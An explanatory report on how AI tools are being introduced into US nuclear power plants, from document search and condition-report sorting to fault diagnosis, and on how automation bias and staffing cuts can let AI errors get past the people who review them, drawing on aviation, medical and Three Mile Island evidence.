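# Automation bias and staffing when AI is introduced in nuclear power plants

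## How a nuclear plant is staffed and where AI is used now

Nuclear power plants have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the work that engineers, maintenance planners and operators used to do unaided. The programs search technical records, sort defect reports, draft work plans and suggest why a pump is vibrating. Anyone judging whether such a change is safe must determine whether staff will notice when a program is wrong, and how many people the plant still needs once the program does part of their job. Human-error researchers study the first question under the name automation bias. This report covers only civil reactors that supply electricity, not nuclear weapons.

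Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* reports that a nuclear plant employs more than 500 people. Only a small share of them ever work the reactor's controls. The rest inspect, repair, plan, analyse and document, and their work determines the condition of the equipment the control room relies on.

### The crew on shift

A reactor runs day and night, so a plant keeps several complete crews. US plants commonly have five or six, working twelve-hour shifts, with one crew at a time in training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, sets a minimum crew for each shift. Titles and duties differ somewhat between countries, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organisation, publishes common guidance. Its *Conduct of Operations at Nuclear Power Plants* covers the structure of the operations department,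 behaviour in the control room, and the duty to stay within the plant's operational limits and conditions. The US arrangement matters most here because most of the AI tools described below are in US plants.

The reactor operator works the control panels, moving the control rods, starting pumps, opening valves and responding to alarms. A senior reactor operator directs that work. Usually one senior reactor operator is the control room supervisor and another, the shift manager, is responsible for the whole plant. Reactor operators and senior reactor operators are both licensed operators, meaning that each holds a personal NRC licence for a particular plant. They earn the licence through long training and examinations, and keep it through regular retraining and tests on a simulator that reproduces the control room.

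The shift technical advisor has engineering training and does not operate the controls in that role. The NRC created the post after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators misread the state of the cooling system and cut back the emergency water supply when the core had too little water. The advisor stays out of the sequence of actions and checks whether the crew understands the plant's condition correctly. At many plants, a senior reactor operator with the right education also serves as the advisor.

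Field operators hold no NRC licence. They walk through the buildings taking a set list of readings, operate valves and breakers that have no switch in the control room, and make equipment safe before maintenance staff open it. They also notice things that no instrument detects, such as a smell of hot oil or a puddle under a flange.

During normal operation, the crew mostly monitors and checks the plant. They log readings, test standby equipment on a fixed schedule, adjust power, and decide which maintenance may go ahead and in what order. Operators follow written procedures for nearly all of this, reading and marking off each step. For steps where a mistake would matter, a second person does an independent verification, which means checking the step without relying on the first person's result.

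In an accident, an automatic protection system usually acts first, dropping the control rods and stopping the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel keeps producing heat, however, because radioactive fission products continue to decay. This heat is about 6 or 7% of full power at the moment of shutdown and still more than 1% an hour later. The crew then has to make sure it is removed. The reactor operators carry out a few checks from memory (rods in, turbine stopped, emergency power available). The supervisor opens the emergency procedure and reads each step aloud, and an operator performs it and reports the result.

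These procedures start from symptoms, such as falling pressure or rising temperature, so that the crew can act correctly before anyone knows the cause. Meanwhile, the technical advisor follows a separate set of checks on whether the core is covered and cooled and the containment building is intact. The shift manager decides how serious the emergency is and alerts the authorities, and field operators go out to do what can't be done from the control panels. The plant's safety analysis relies on some of these actions, which analysts call credited human actions. At some plants, for instance, the crew must switch the emergency cooling pumps from an emptying tank to the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment.

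### Five terms for relying on a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, an engineer might ask a search program whether a certain valve has failed at other plants, receive a fluent answer with three citations, and close the question without opening the database of past events. The answer may well be correct, but the engineer has relied on the program's search instead of doing an independent one.

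When the output is wrong, a user can make an *omission error*, missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a program files a report of rising vibration on a cooling-water pump as routine, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged reports never sees it. A user can also make a *commission error*, following a wrong automated recommendation despite available contrary evidence. For example, a diagnostic program attributes a low water reading to a faulty sensor, and the operator carries on as if the level were normal, even though a second gauge on the same panel shows the same fall.

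*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its real reliability warrants. For example, a supervisor who checks one in a hundred of a program's classifications is complacent if the program gets one in twenty wrong, but may be sensible if it gets one in a hundred thousand wrong and only on unimportant matters. Judging whether a supervisor is complacent therefore requires knowing how often the program errs and how much its errors matter, as well as how often the supervisor checks it.

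The *degree of automation* is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to advising to acting. A program for defect reports can collect similar past reports and leave the judgement to a person, propose a classification for a person to accept or reject, or file the report itself without human review. The software might be almost identical in all three cases, but the person's job is very different.

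### How widespread the tools are

IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an international engineers' society, reported in early October 2026 that nearly all 94 US reactors could bring AI into their operations that year, and that most had done so. IT之家 relayed the report to Chinese readers in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*. These figures describe access more than use. ScottMadden, a consultancy that sells advice on such projects, tracked more than 60 deployments at more than 10 US operators in *AI in Nuclear Operations*, from trials to production tools. Roughly 60% of them were in active use but had no quantified operating benefit. Engineers and managers told the consultants that they saved time, but few companies could put a value on it.

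AI tools differ greatly in how directly an error could affect the reactor, which is what matters for safety. A wrong answer from some tools has to pass through an engineer, a planner, a reviewer and a technician before it affects any equipment, while a program at the other extreme would move a control rod itself.

### Document search

The largest launch of 2026 was a search tool called the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian company that makes AI software for the nuclear industry, announced on 18 August that NIVA was available to the whole North American fleet. The company worked on it with three industry bodies: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which operators review one another's plants and share reports of events; EPRI, the power companies' research institute; and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), their trade association.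 Users can ask a Knowledge Assistant questions in plain language, or search for past events with an Operating Experience Assistant, named after the industry's term for records of what has gone wrong at one's own plant or elsewhere. Both assistants went through a six-month pilot. Early users included Constellation Energy, the largest US nuclear operator, which has 21 reactors according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* and 26 according to Atomic Canyon's release.

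The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, as Austin (2026) indicated in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, slides he presented for EPRI at an NRC symposium in March. One model converts the question and every passage in the library into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks out the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A language model then writes an answer from those passages, with citations. The library holds NRC guides, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports, and the retrieval models, a family called FERMI, learned the industry's vocabulary from more than 53 million pages of NRC documents, World Nuclear News reported.

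Citations help users catch only one of the two kinds of mistake this design allows. If the language model misstates a passage, a reader who follows the citation can see the mistake. If the retrieval step misses the one report that mattered, the answer still looks complete and every citation in it is correct. This can lead to an omission error that a user would not catch even by opening every cited source.

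Outsiders do not know how often either mistake happens. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, wrote that an earlier installation at the Diablo Canyon plant in California had "proved" that the software could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors. The magazine gave no test, sample or error count to support this, and neither did Atomic Canyon at the launch. Austin was more careful and put a notice on the first slide saying that all the screenshots showed unverified output.

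Atomic Canyon announced the Diablo Canyon installation in November 2024 and described it as the first generative AI system on site at a US nuclear plant. The system indexed over two billion pages of old technical documents. One utility hopes to cut search times from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM.

### Sorting condition reports

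Anyone at a plant who finds a problem, from a dripping valve to a missed signature, records it in a condition report. A senior reactor operator judges whether the affected equipment can still do its safety job. A screening committee, typically of managers, decides how significant the problem is and who must fix it. The industry calls this process the corrective action programme. A misclassified report can leave a fault in place, for example in a standby pump needed only in an accident.

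Nuclearn, a Phoenix company founded in 2021 by two former employees of the Palo Verde nuclear plant, sells a program called CAP AI that does this sorting. It assigns reports to categories and routes them to the people responsible. SJF Ventures, an investor in Nuclearn, says in *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* that about half of the US fleet uses the program. Nuclearn's own counts cover all its products. They are more than 65 reactors worldwide, in De Chant (2025), *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI*, and over 70 facilities in North America and the UK, in Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk*, where "facilities" may not mean reactors.

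SJF Ventures also gave the most specific published performance figures for such a tool in a plant. In one unnamed case, CAP AI and a companion program automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports, saved engineers over 5,600 hours and maintained 99.95% accuracy. The companion program makes evaluations under the Maintenance Rule, the NRC regulation that requires plants to track failures of important equipment and act when maintenance is not working.

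Eighty-seven per cent of 38,000 is about 33,000 reports, so the time saved comes to about ten minutes per report. An error rate of 0.05% would leave about 17 of them wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on which reports were wrong, and the investor did not say which they were or who decided what the right answers were. Serious defects are rare among condition reports, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool finds them. If one report in 2,000 were serious, a program that called every report routine would also be 99.95% accurate. A plant that wants to rely on such a tool would need to know what share of the serious reports it caught.

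The savings are smaller than the percentages suggest. Nuclearn bases its own estimate on screening about 40 reports a day, at 15 minutes each by hand, and automating about half of them. That saves five hours a day, or roughly 1,800 hours a year, about what one full-time employee works.

ScottMadden's consultants want AI to do more than clerical work. They think the important question is whether every condition report still needs to reach the screening committee, and they advise plants to rethink the committee process where AI can reliably do the first screening. That would raise the degree of automation from advising to acting for most reports. People would then see only the exceptions the program picks out, so nobody would catch an omission error unless the plant also checked a sample of the reports the program let through.

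### Drafting and operating-experience agents

Some plants have built their own tools. Southern Nuclear, whose plants include the four-unit Vogtle plant in Georgia, lets employees use Microsoft's Copilot to create "agents", which are chat programs set up for one purpose. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports that more than 850 employees were active Copilot users by December 2025. The article, written by a communications manager at the company, describes benefits but gives no measurements and mentions no failures.

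Three agents serve the maintenance teams. The Fleet Operating Experience agent, in use since June 2025, finds records of earlier problems for people troubleshooting equipment or preparing work packages (the instructions, drawings and precautions that a technician carries to the job). The Safety Advisor agent, developed by an employee in Vogtle's safety programme, looks up safety procedures and federal workplace-safety guidance so that planners can include the right precautions in the package. The third agent helps managers draft improvement plans.

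An error in one of these drafts can affect the plant more directly than an error in a search for general knowledge, because technicians work from the text. The users Burkett mentions include instrumentation and control technicians, who maintain a plant's sensors and control circuits. A planner edits each draft and someone approves it, the technician can catch errors from their own knowledge, and most of the important equipment is tested after the work. All of these checks existed before the agents, but planners could look less closely at a draft that arrives already complete. ScottMadden found that tools built by employees were the cheapest and quickest to bring into use, but that their quality depends on whether a central team refines them before release.

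Commercial products do similar work. Nuclearn's AtomAssist writes evaluations and work plans and summarises long documents. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reported that, in a US government trial, AI turned a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in a day.

### Fault diagnosis and forecasts of the core

A diagnostic tool is used to infer what is physically happening in the plant. Until recently, such tools were confined to laboratories and trials. Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) chose three technologies to move towards use, after discussions with a large North American utility: drones and robots, automated work management, and digital twins for condition monitoring. A digital twin is a computer model that receives data from a real machine and shows when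 the machine departs from expected behaviour. Argonne National Laboratory plans to offer its diagnostic program, PRO-AID, to new plants and is considering it for old ones, according to *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, Slashdot's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

Commercial products have followed. Nuclearn (2026) announced Equipment AI on 30 July and said it was already in use at several plants. It combines sensor data with work history, operators' logs, condition reports and design documents to help engineers tell nuisance alarms from real problems. The company reported significant improvements in response time but gave no figures and did not name the plants. Energy Daily had earlier relayed the company's claim that another of its models, Gamma2, used 20 years of records to find the solution to a long-standing fault in an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant in under four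 hours. One success chosen by the vendor is weak evidence of reliability, but it does show that these tools are moving towards equipment that matters for safety. Auxiliary feedwater pumps supply water to remove heat from a shut-down reactor when the normal supply fails, so a wrong diagnosis that left one faulty would weaken a defence against an accident.

NIVA will probably move the same way. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its third module, for troubleshooting, will take plant staff step by step through a technical problem and suggest possible points of failure, with citations. In March, Austin expected the module in the second quarter of 2026; in August, Atomic Canyon was still developing it, with a pilot due later in the year. Commission errors become the main danger with this kind of tool because it gives engineers suggested faults to act on, rather than search results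 to read. Plant records also overwhelmingly cover ordinary days, and Simay Akar, an energy specialist and senior member of the IEEE, told Communications of the ACM that an AI system may behave unexpectedly in an extraordinary situation.

Among the tools in regular use, the ones closest to the reactor forecast how the core will behave. Blue Wave AI Labs supplies them for boiling water reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Constellation agreed in February 2022 to use Blue Wave's products for fuel reload design and cycle management at all its boiling water reactors. One product forecasts the core's eigenvalue, a measure of how near the chain reaction is to sustaining itself. Another, ThermalLimits.ai, forecasts how close the fuel will come to its thermal limits, which protect it from overheating. The IAEA gave Blue Wave, Constellation and Southern Nuclear an innovation award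 for ThermalLimits.ai in September 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025).

Engineers who distrust a forecast leave extra margin when they plan a fuel cycle. A better forecast lets them leave less, so the plant gets more energy from its fuel. Southern Nuclear (2025) linked the tool to getting the most out of its units while demand is growing. But a thinner margin absorbs less of the error when a forecast is wrong in the unsafe direction. The forecast is used for planning, though, and a separate core-monitoring system still shows operators the real limits as the reactor runs. The evidence is also better than for the office tools. ScottMadden found that core optimisation had run fleetwide through several operating cycles with publicly documented fuel savings, although those savings are little evidence about rare errors.

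### Closed-loop control, and what keeps AI off the controls

In closed-loop control, a program reads the instruments and adjusts the reactor with no person in between. Ordinary automatic controllers have done this for decades for particular quantities, such as water level, using fixed and well-understood rules. Using AI for this is still a research subject. Researchers from Idaho National Laboratory, the University of Illinois and Purdue University used a geographically distributed control system to adjust the power of PUR-1, Purdue's small research reactor, remotely, automatically and in real time, according to a July 2026 notice alongside Nuclear News' *IAEA publishes 2026 World Fusion Outlook*. The notice does not mention AI.

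Commercial plants keep office tools separate from the controls as a cybersecurity measure. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Cyber Security* explains that every power reactor licensee must carry out a cybersecurity plan, and that plants isolate the digital equipment that performs critical safety and security functions from outside networks, including the internet. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* adds that the critical systems are also either disconnected from the plant's internal networks or placed behind hardware devices that separate the control system from front-office computers. NIVA, CAP AI and the Copilot agents belong on the office side, so none of them can send a command to a pump or a control rod.

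This bars a connection to the isolated system, but not all use of AI. A person can still bring a mistake into the system from memory or from a printed work package. A program running inside the system would instead have to meet the NRC's requirements for safety software and for changes to a licensed plant.

People in the field have made broader promises to keep AI away from the controls, but these are not binding. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) reports that Xingang Zhao, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tennessee, says the industry is not going to let AI "take control" of reactors. He wants AI to support decisions but not make them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear is being deployed to support AI*. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, expects people to be involved in running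 plants for a very long time and does not want a machine to make decisions that could affect operations, according to IT之家.

Rian Bahran, deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors at the US Department of Energy, spoke at an IAEA symposium in December 2025. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reported that one of his slides put human involvement in future AI-controlled plants at less than five per cent "during normal operations". A critic quoted by 404 Media called the claims "quite concerning" and more dangerous than earlier proposals. The figure applies to plants that do not exist yet, and only to normal operations, when a crew has the fewest decisions to make.

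### Why the industry wants AI

Companies give three main reasons, and most of the figures come from sellers and their backers.

SJF Ventures says that one in four nuclear workers is retiring and that far fewer graduates are seeking jobs at existing plants than a decade ago, but it gives no source for either claim. Experienced engineers take with them knowledge that is only partly recorded in old reports. A search tool can recover the recorded part. Brad Fox, chief executive of Nuclearn, lists the loss of this knowledge among the industry's biggest risks, along with alarm fatigue, in which too many alarms dull attention.

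Expansion adds to this pressure. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported at NIVA's launch that power companies want to get more output from existing plants, reopen closed ones and build new ones while engineers are scarce. The Department of Energy projects a need for more than 375,000 skilled nuclear workers by 2050, according to the American Nuclear Society. Part of the new demand for power comes from AI. Jerrold Vincent, Nuclearn's other founder, told IEEE Spectrum that people who have staked their future on AI are keen on nuclear power because their data centres need electricity. He also argued that AI is well suited to handling the industry's worst burdens, which are its complicated regulations and its administrative and maintenance systems.

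The third reason is cost, and the industry is less clear about what cutting costs will mean for jobs. Lauderdale told Axios that the aim is to help workers do more and never to replace them. Nuclearn similarly advertises more output "without increasing headcount", but it also aims to cut plants' operations and maintenance costs by 30 to 50%, Energy Daily reported. Wages are a large part of those costs at a plant with more than 500 employees, and Nuclearn estimates that its screening tool saves one employee's hours. Savings of 30 to 50% would have to come from many more tasks or from a smaller staff.

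## How an AI error gets past the person who should catch it

The fewer people a plant keeps to work with its AI tools, the more it depends on those who remain to notice when a tool is wrong. For most of the tools described above, safety depends on a person who reviews the draft, accepts the classification or confirms the diagnosis. Experiments since the 1990s, first in flight simulators and later with doctors, have shown that competent people who know well that a tool makes mistakes can still let an error through.

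### How checking fades

Suppose a maintenance engineer reviews a program's classifications of condition reports. In the first weeks, she reads every report's description, looks up the equipment's history and compares her judgement with the program's. They nearly always agree. Each comparison takes several minutes, and her supervisor can see the work this delays, but nobody sees the rare error that a check would have prevented. So for familiar equipment she starts reading only the program's summary. Some months later, she opens a report only if the program marks it as significant.

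By then, she has come to treat an unmarked report as one the program has examined and found harmless, although the program may have been unable to recognise the fault. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper on AI in nuclear safety review, describes this as the mechanism behind omission errors, in which people take the absence of an alert as information even when it reflects only the limits of what the system can detect.

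The engineer gradually checks fewer reports without ever deciding to stop. Her experience seems to justify each reduction, but each one also leaves her with less new experience to judge by. Suppose the program misclassifies 2% of reports, 40 reports arrive each working day, and she recognises every error she looks at. If she checks one report in ten, she finds an error about every two and a half weeks. If she checks one in fifty, she finds one about every three months. The program's error rate hasn't changed, but she now finds errors a fifth as often, which looks like a reason to check even less.

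Stein argues that a review aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most harm after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. He acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear work, because plants and regulators have only begun to use such aids. Most experiments have also covered only minutes or hours, while an engineer's habits change over months.

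Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments up to that time and explained both complacency and automation bias as effects of how people distribute their attention. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The person neglects the automated task because doing so has caused no harm so far. They may stop looking at the raw evidence, such as the gauge or the original report, or may look at it without taking it in because they have already decided what it will show. Neither lapse has any consequence until the tool fails, and a failure that the person notices restores the checking, at least for a time.

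On this account, experience protects staff only partly, and Parasuraman and Manzey did find complacency in experts as well as beginners. The account also suggests that staff are most likely to miss an AI error when they have the most competing tasks, which is during a refuelling outage, with hundreds of maintenance jobs running at once, and in the first minutes of an emergency.

### The cockpit experiments

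The basic measurements come from aviation. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, ran a series of studies. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a monitoring aid, a panel that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told those students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

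The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (The report's discussion section gives a miss rate of 35% for the aided group, which doesn't match its own averages.) Checking took very little effort, since the gauges were on the same screen as the aid's messages.

The aid also gave six wrong directions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

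Over all 100 events in the study, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the study as a warning about modern cockpit design. The overall scores count every event equally, however, whereas at a plant the few serious faults matter most.

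The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A plant that only reminds its staff that AI makes mistakes may therefore be telling them something they already believe. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. The students filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so some of them may have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

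Professional training did not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers could not produce that effect by imposing accountability on them. Some pilots later remembered seeing cues confirming the automated message when no such cues had been present. An operator's sincere memory of having checked is therefore weak evidence, in a plant incident investigation, that the check took place. People's predictions about their own behaviour are also unreliable. Stein recounts that pilots in the same research programme had said they would not shut down an engine on a false automated alert, and then did so in the simulator.

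Nuclear plants rely heavily on a second person to catch errors. Skitka tested this kind of check in another study, in which 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The second member also did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made as many errors as the students who flew alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every direction made no difference, nor did telling students that they must verify. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced only the commission errors. Across all the groups, students followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong directions, or 54%.

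The two students sat at one screen and saw the aid's message at the same moment, so the study did not quite test independent verification as nuclear plants define it. It does not show how much better a second operator would do if they reached a conclusion before seeing the tool's output.

### Seeing the conflict

An operator could make a commission error by seeing a gauge that contradicts the computer but discounting it because the computer seems more authoritative, or by never taking in the gauge reading at all. To distinguish these possibilities, Skitka used written scenarios that showed readers both sources.

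In one experiment, 61 students imagined they were shift supervisors at a nuclear plant. Half read that the computer had reported a failure of coolant flow and recommended an emergency shutdown, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the failure and the computer reported that all was well. The students knew how reliable each source was, either 80% or 90%, and chose whether to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.04, or almost no preference.

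They did lean towards whichever source indicated a shutdown. The average was 0.36 when the computer did and −0.38 when the gauges did, and the lean was stronger if a mistaken decision to keep running could have released radioactivity. So people who could see the disagreement did not favour the computer. This fits the attentional account, in which errors get through because nobody notices the disagreement. The evidence is limited, because the participants were students reading a page with nothing else to do, while a crew may have alarms sounding. Real instruments also do not come with a stated percentage of reliability. The next section covers simulator studies with nuclear tasks, which are closer to real conditions.

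### Experts and a wrong number

More recently, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first did this alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. In both rounds, they had limited time for half of the images.

The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but it also produced an automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate counts the cases where an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer because of wrong AI advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

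The researchers also measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts once a person has seen it. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice they receive, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. A pathologist who first says 30%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 45% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Moving halfway is sensible if the advice is sound and independent of one's own view, though in most experiments people move only about 30% of the way. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's number counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and for more when time was short. Giving the AI that much weight is reasonable on average, but it does harm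 when the AI is wrong, and the expert has no easy way to identify those cases.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been confident when working alone. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A plant engineer who feels sure of an AI-assisted diagnosis may be sure partly because the AI gave the same answer.

The study was small and covered a single task. No group repeated the estimates without AI, so some of the 7% may be the ordinary variation that occurs when people estimate the same thing twice. The design may also have protected the participants, because each had already made an independent estimate of every image. An engineer who opens a condition report with the program's classification already filled in has no earlier judgement of her own to rely on.

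### What the missed errors add up to

The share of cases in which an error reaches the plant is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the checker misses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool errs in 2% of cases. A careful checker who misses 10% of those errors lets through errors in 0.2% of all cases, while a checker who misses 55% lets them through in 1.1%, more than five times as many. The higher miss rate is plausible, since students in Skitka's study of pairs followed 54% of the wrong directions.

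Now suppose the plant replaces the tool with one that errs half as often. The careful checker sees fewer errors, relaxes, and eventually misses 55% of them instead of 10%. Undetected errors now occur in 0.55% of cases, nearly three times as many as before. A vendor can measure a tool's error rate before delivery, but the share of errors that staff miss depends on the plant's own people and can rise for years without anyone measuring it.

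The multiplication also assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any of the tool's errors, which isn't true when the tool makes the same mistake every time.

### Built-in bias at a plant

Built-in bias is an error that a tool repeats in the same direction because of its training data, labels, sensors or design. Nuclear plants are prone to it for reasons largely unrelated to software quality.

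One reason the crew may miss an AI error is that serious accidents are so rare. The best-known power reactor accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, happened in three different reactor designs, and most plants have no core-cooling failures of their own on which to train a diagnostic program. Developers use simulator runs instead. A simulator calculates only what engineers have put into it, which may be limited to clean sensor signals, one fault at a time and physical models tuned to expected conditions. A program trained on such runs can go wrong wherever the real plant behaves differently. The crew may not notice, because they practised for accidents on a simulator built on similar assumptions.

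An AI can also learn errors from its training labels. A program that sorts condition reports learns from how people sorted them in the past. If screening committees spent ten years wrongly filing slight vibration on a certain pump as routine, the program will do the same. Developers usually test the program on other reports from the same archive, where the committees' decisions again count as the right answers, so repeating their mistake raises the program's measured accuracy.

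The AI and the operator's display may also take their readings from the same sensor. If a water-level transmitter drifts high, the diagnostic program and the panel gauge will both indicate a normal level. The operator believes that two sources have confirmed the level, but both rely on the same transmitter. If two independent sources are each wrong 2% of the time, both will be wrong at once 0.04% of the time. If one transmitter causes all their errors, both will be wrong at once 2% of the time, which is 50 times as often.

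These are inferences from how developers build such programs, and a plant would have to measure how large the resulting errors are in its own tools.

### Why a consistent error is harder to notice

Suppose a failing pump leads to three condition reports in a month. A program that misfiles one report in ten at random will misfile all three in only one such month in a thousand. In the other months, at least one report reaches an engineer, who may then ask why any others did not. A program with a built-in bias about that pump will misfile all three every time, so the engineer never sees an inconsistency in the filing that would prompt that question.

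The usual ways of checking also fail against a consistent error. Running the program again gives the same answer, and looking up how the plant treated similar reports turns up the decisions the program learned from. The program may be excellent on everything else, which leads the engineer to trust it on the one kind of report where it is unreliable. Once somebody has recognised the pattern, however, the plant can search for every report it affected, which is impossible with random errors.

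In a 2023 experiment, clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. According to Stein's summary of the trial, advice from an accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also gave explanations, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different from the drop without explanations.

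AI models have improved a great deal since the trial, but it measured how clinicians respond to wrong advice, which a better model does not change by itself. Even with the smaller gain of 2.9 points, a tool would help on average as long as its advice was biased in fewer than about one case in five. That average is not very reassuring for a nuclear plant, because a biased tool could be wrong about the same safety pump every time.

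Auditing a sample of the output is the obvious way to look for such errors, and a second example shows how many it can find. In the investor's account in the previous section, a program handled 87% of 38,000 condition reports, or about 33,000. If it misclassified 0.5% of those, ten times the rate the investor claimed, about 165 reports would be wrong. A random audit of 5% of the program's output would examine about 1,650 reports and would be expected to include about 8 of the wrong ones.

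Finding eight errors in 1,650 audited classifications would give the plant a fair estimate of the program's overall error rate, but the other 157 or so errors would stay misfiled. If ten of the 165 errors concerned a particular fault that the program never recognises, the audit would have about a 60% chance of including none of them. An auditor who sees the program's classification first, or who judges by the same past decisions that trained it, may also approve the errors that the audit does include.

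### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

Long before nuclear plants used AI, a light on a control panel helped cause the worst accident at a US commercial reactor. On 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The reactor shut down and the pressure fell. The valve should then have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and coolant escaped.

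A light on the panel showed only whether the valve's electrical control had power, and so whether the valve had received a command to open. Nothing on the panel measured the valve's position. The light had come on when the valve opened, so when it went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

Other evidence suggested that the valve was open. The pipe downstream of it was hot, but the valve had been leaking for some time before the accident and the crew were used to high readings there. Pressure was rising in the tank that collected the discharge, but its gauge was behind the main panels. A water-level instrument gave a high reading because steam was forming elsewhere in the system. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency water. The leak lasted more than two hours, until a supervisor who had come in for the next shift suspected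 the relief valve and the crew closed a backup valve in the same line. By then, part of the core was uncovered, and about half of the core eventually melted.

Much of this resembles the experiments. People treated an indication they normally trusted as if it showed what they needed to know, and the evidence against it either had a harmless explanation or was out of sight. The person who questioned the indication had not spent the previous two hours believing that the valve was shut.

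The valve light at Three Mile Island is only partly comparable to AI, because it did no analysis and gave no advice. It correctly displayed an electrical state, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to display, and the operators drew the wrong conclusion from it. An engineer could have found the flaw in advance by reading the wiring diagram. The remedy was also simple, and after the accident the NRC required plants to install a direct indication of the valve's position. An AI diagnosis may combine hundreds of inputs and go wrong only for a rare combination of them, which no wiring diagram would reveal. The crew also had poor training for this kind of leak, more than a hundred alarms and no instrument for the water level in the core. The accident is therefore good evidence of how an indication can mislead a trained crew, but it doesn't show how much of the crew's error was automation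 bias.

### What fluent language models change

Unlike a panel light, a language model gives reasons for what it reports, whether it is right or wrong. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for Idaho National Laboratory, discusses adding a chat program to VIPER, a tool that displays the health of plant equipment. Operators could ask about the state of the plant in ordinary language instead of collecting the sensor readings themselves. The review warns that language models can hallucinate, or invent information, and that users who don't notice may draw wrong conclusions. Users who do notice may trust the program less afterwards. The laboratory's own experiments with users were still under way.

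A colleague who is guessing usually shows it by pausing or saying "probably". A language model can make a false statement about a valve in the same assured prose as a true one, so the reader loses a cue that works well with people. The reader may also respond to the wrong cues. Yamani and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies, which found that people's trust in an AI depended on its performance, but also on its apparent personality, human likeness and reputation. They add that when a program retrieves documents to support its answer, a large amount of retrieved text can bury the important message.

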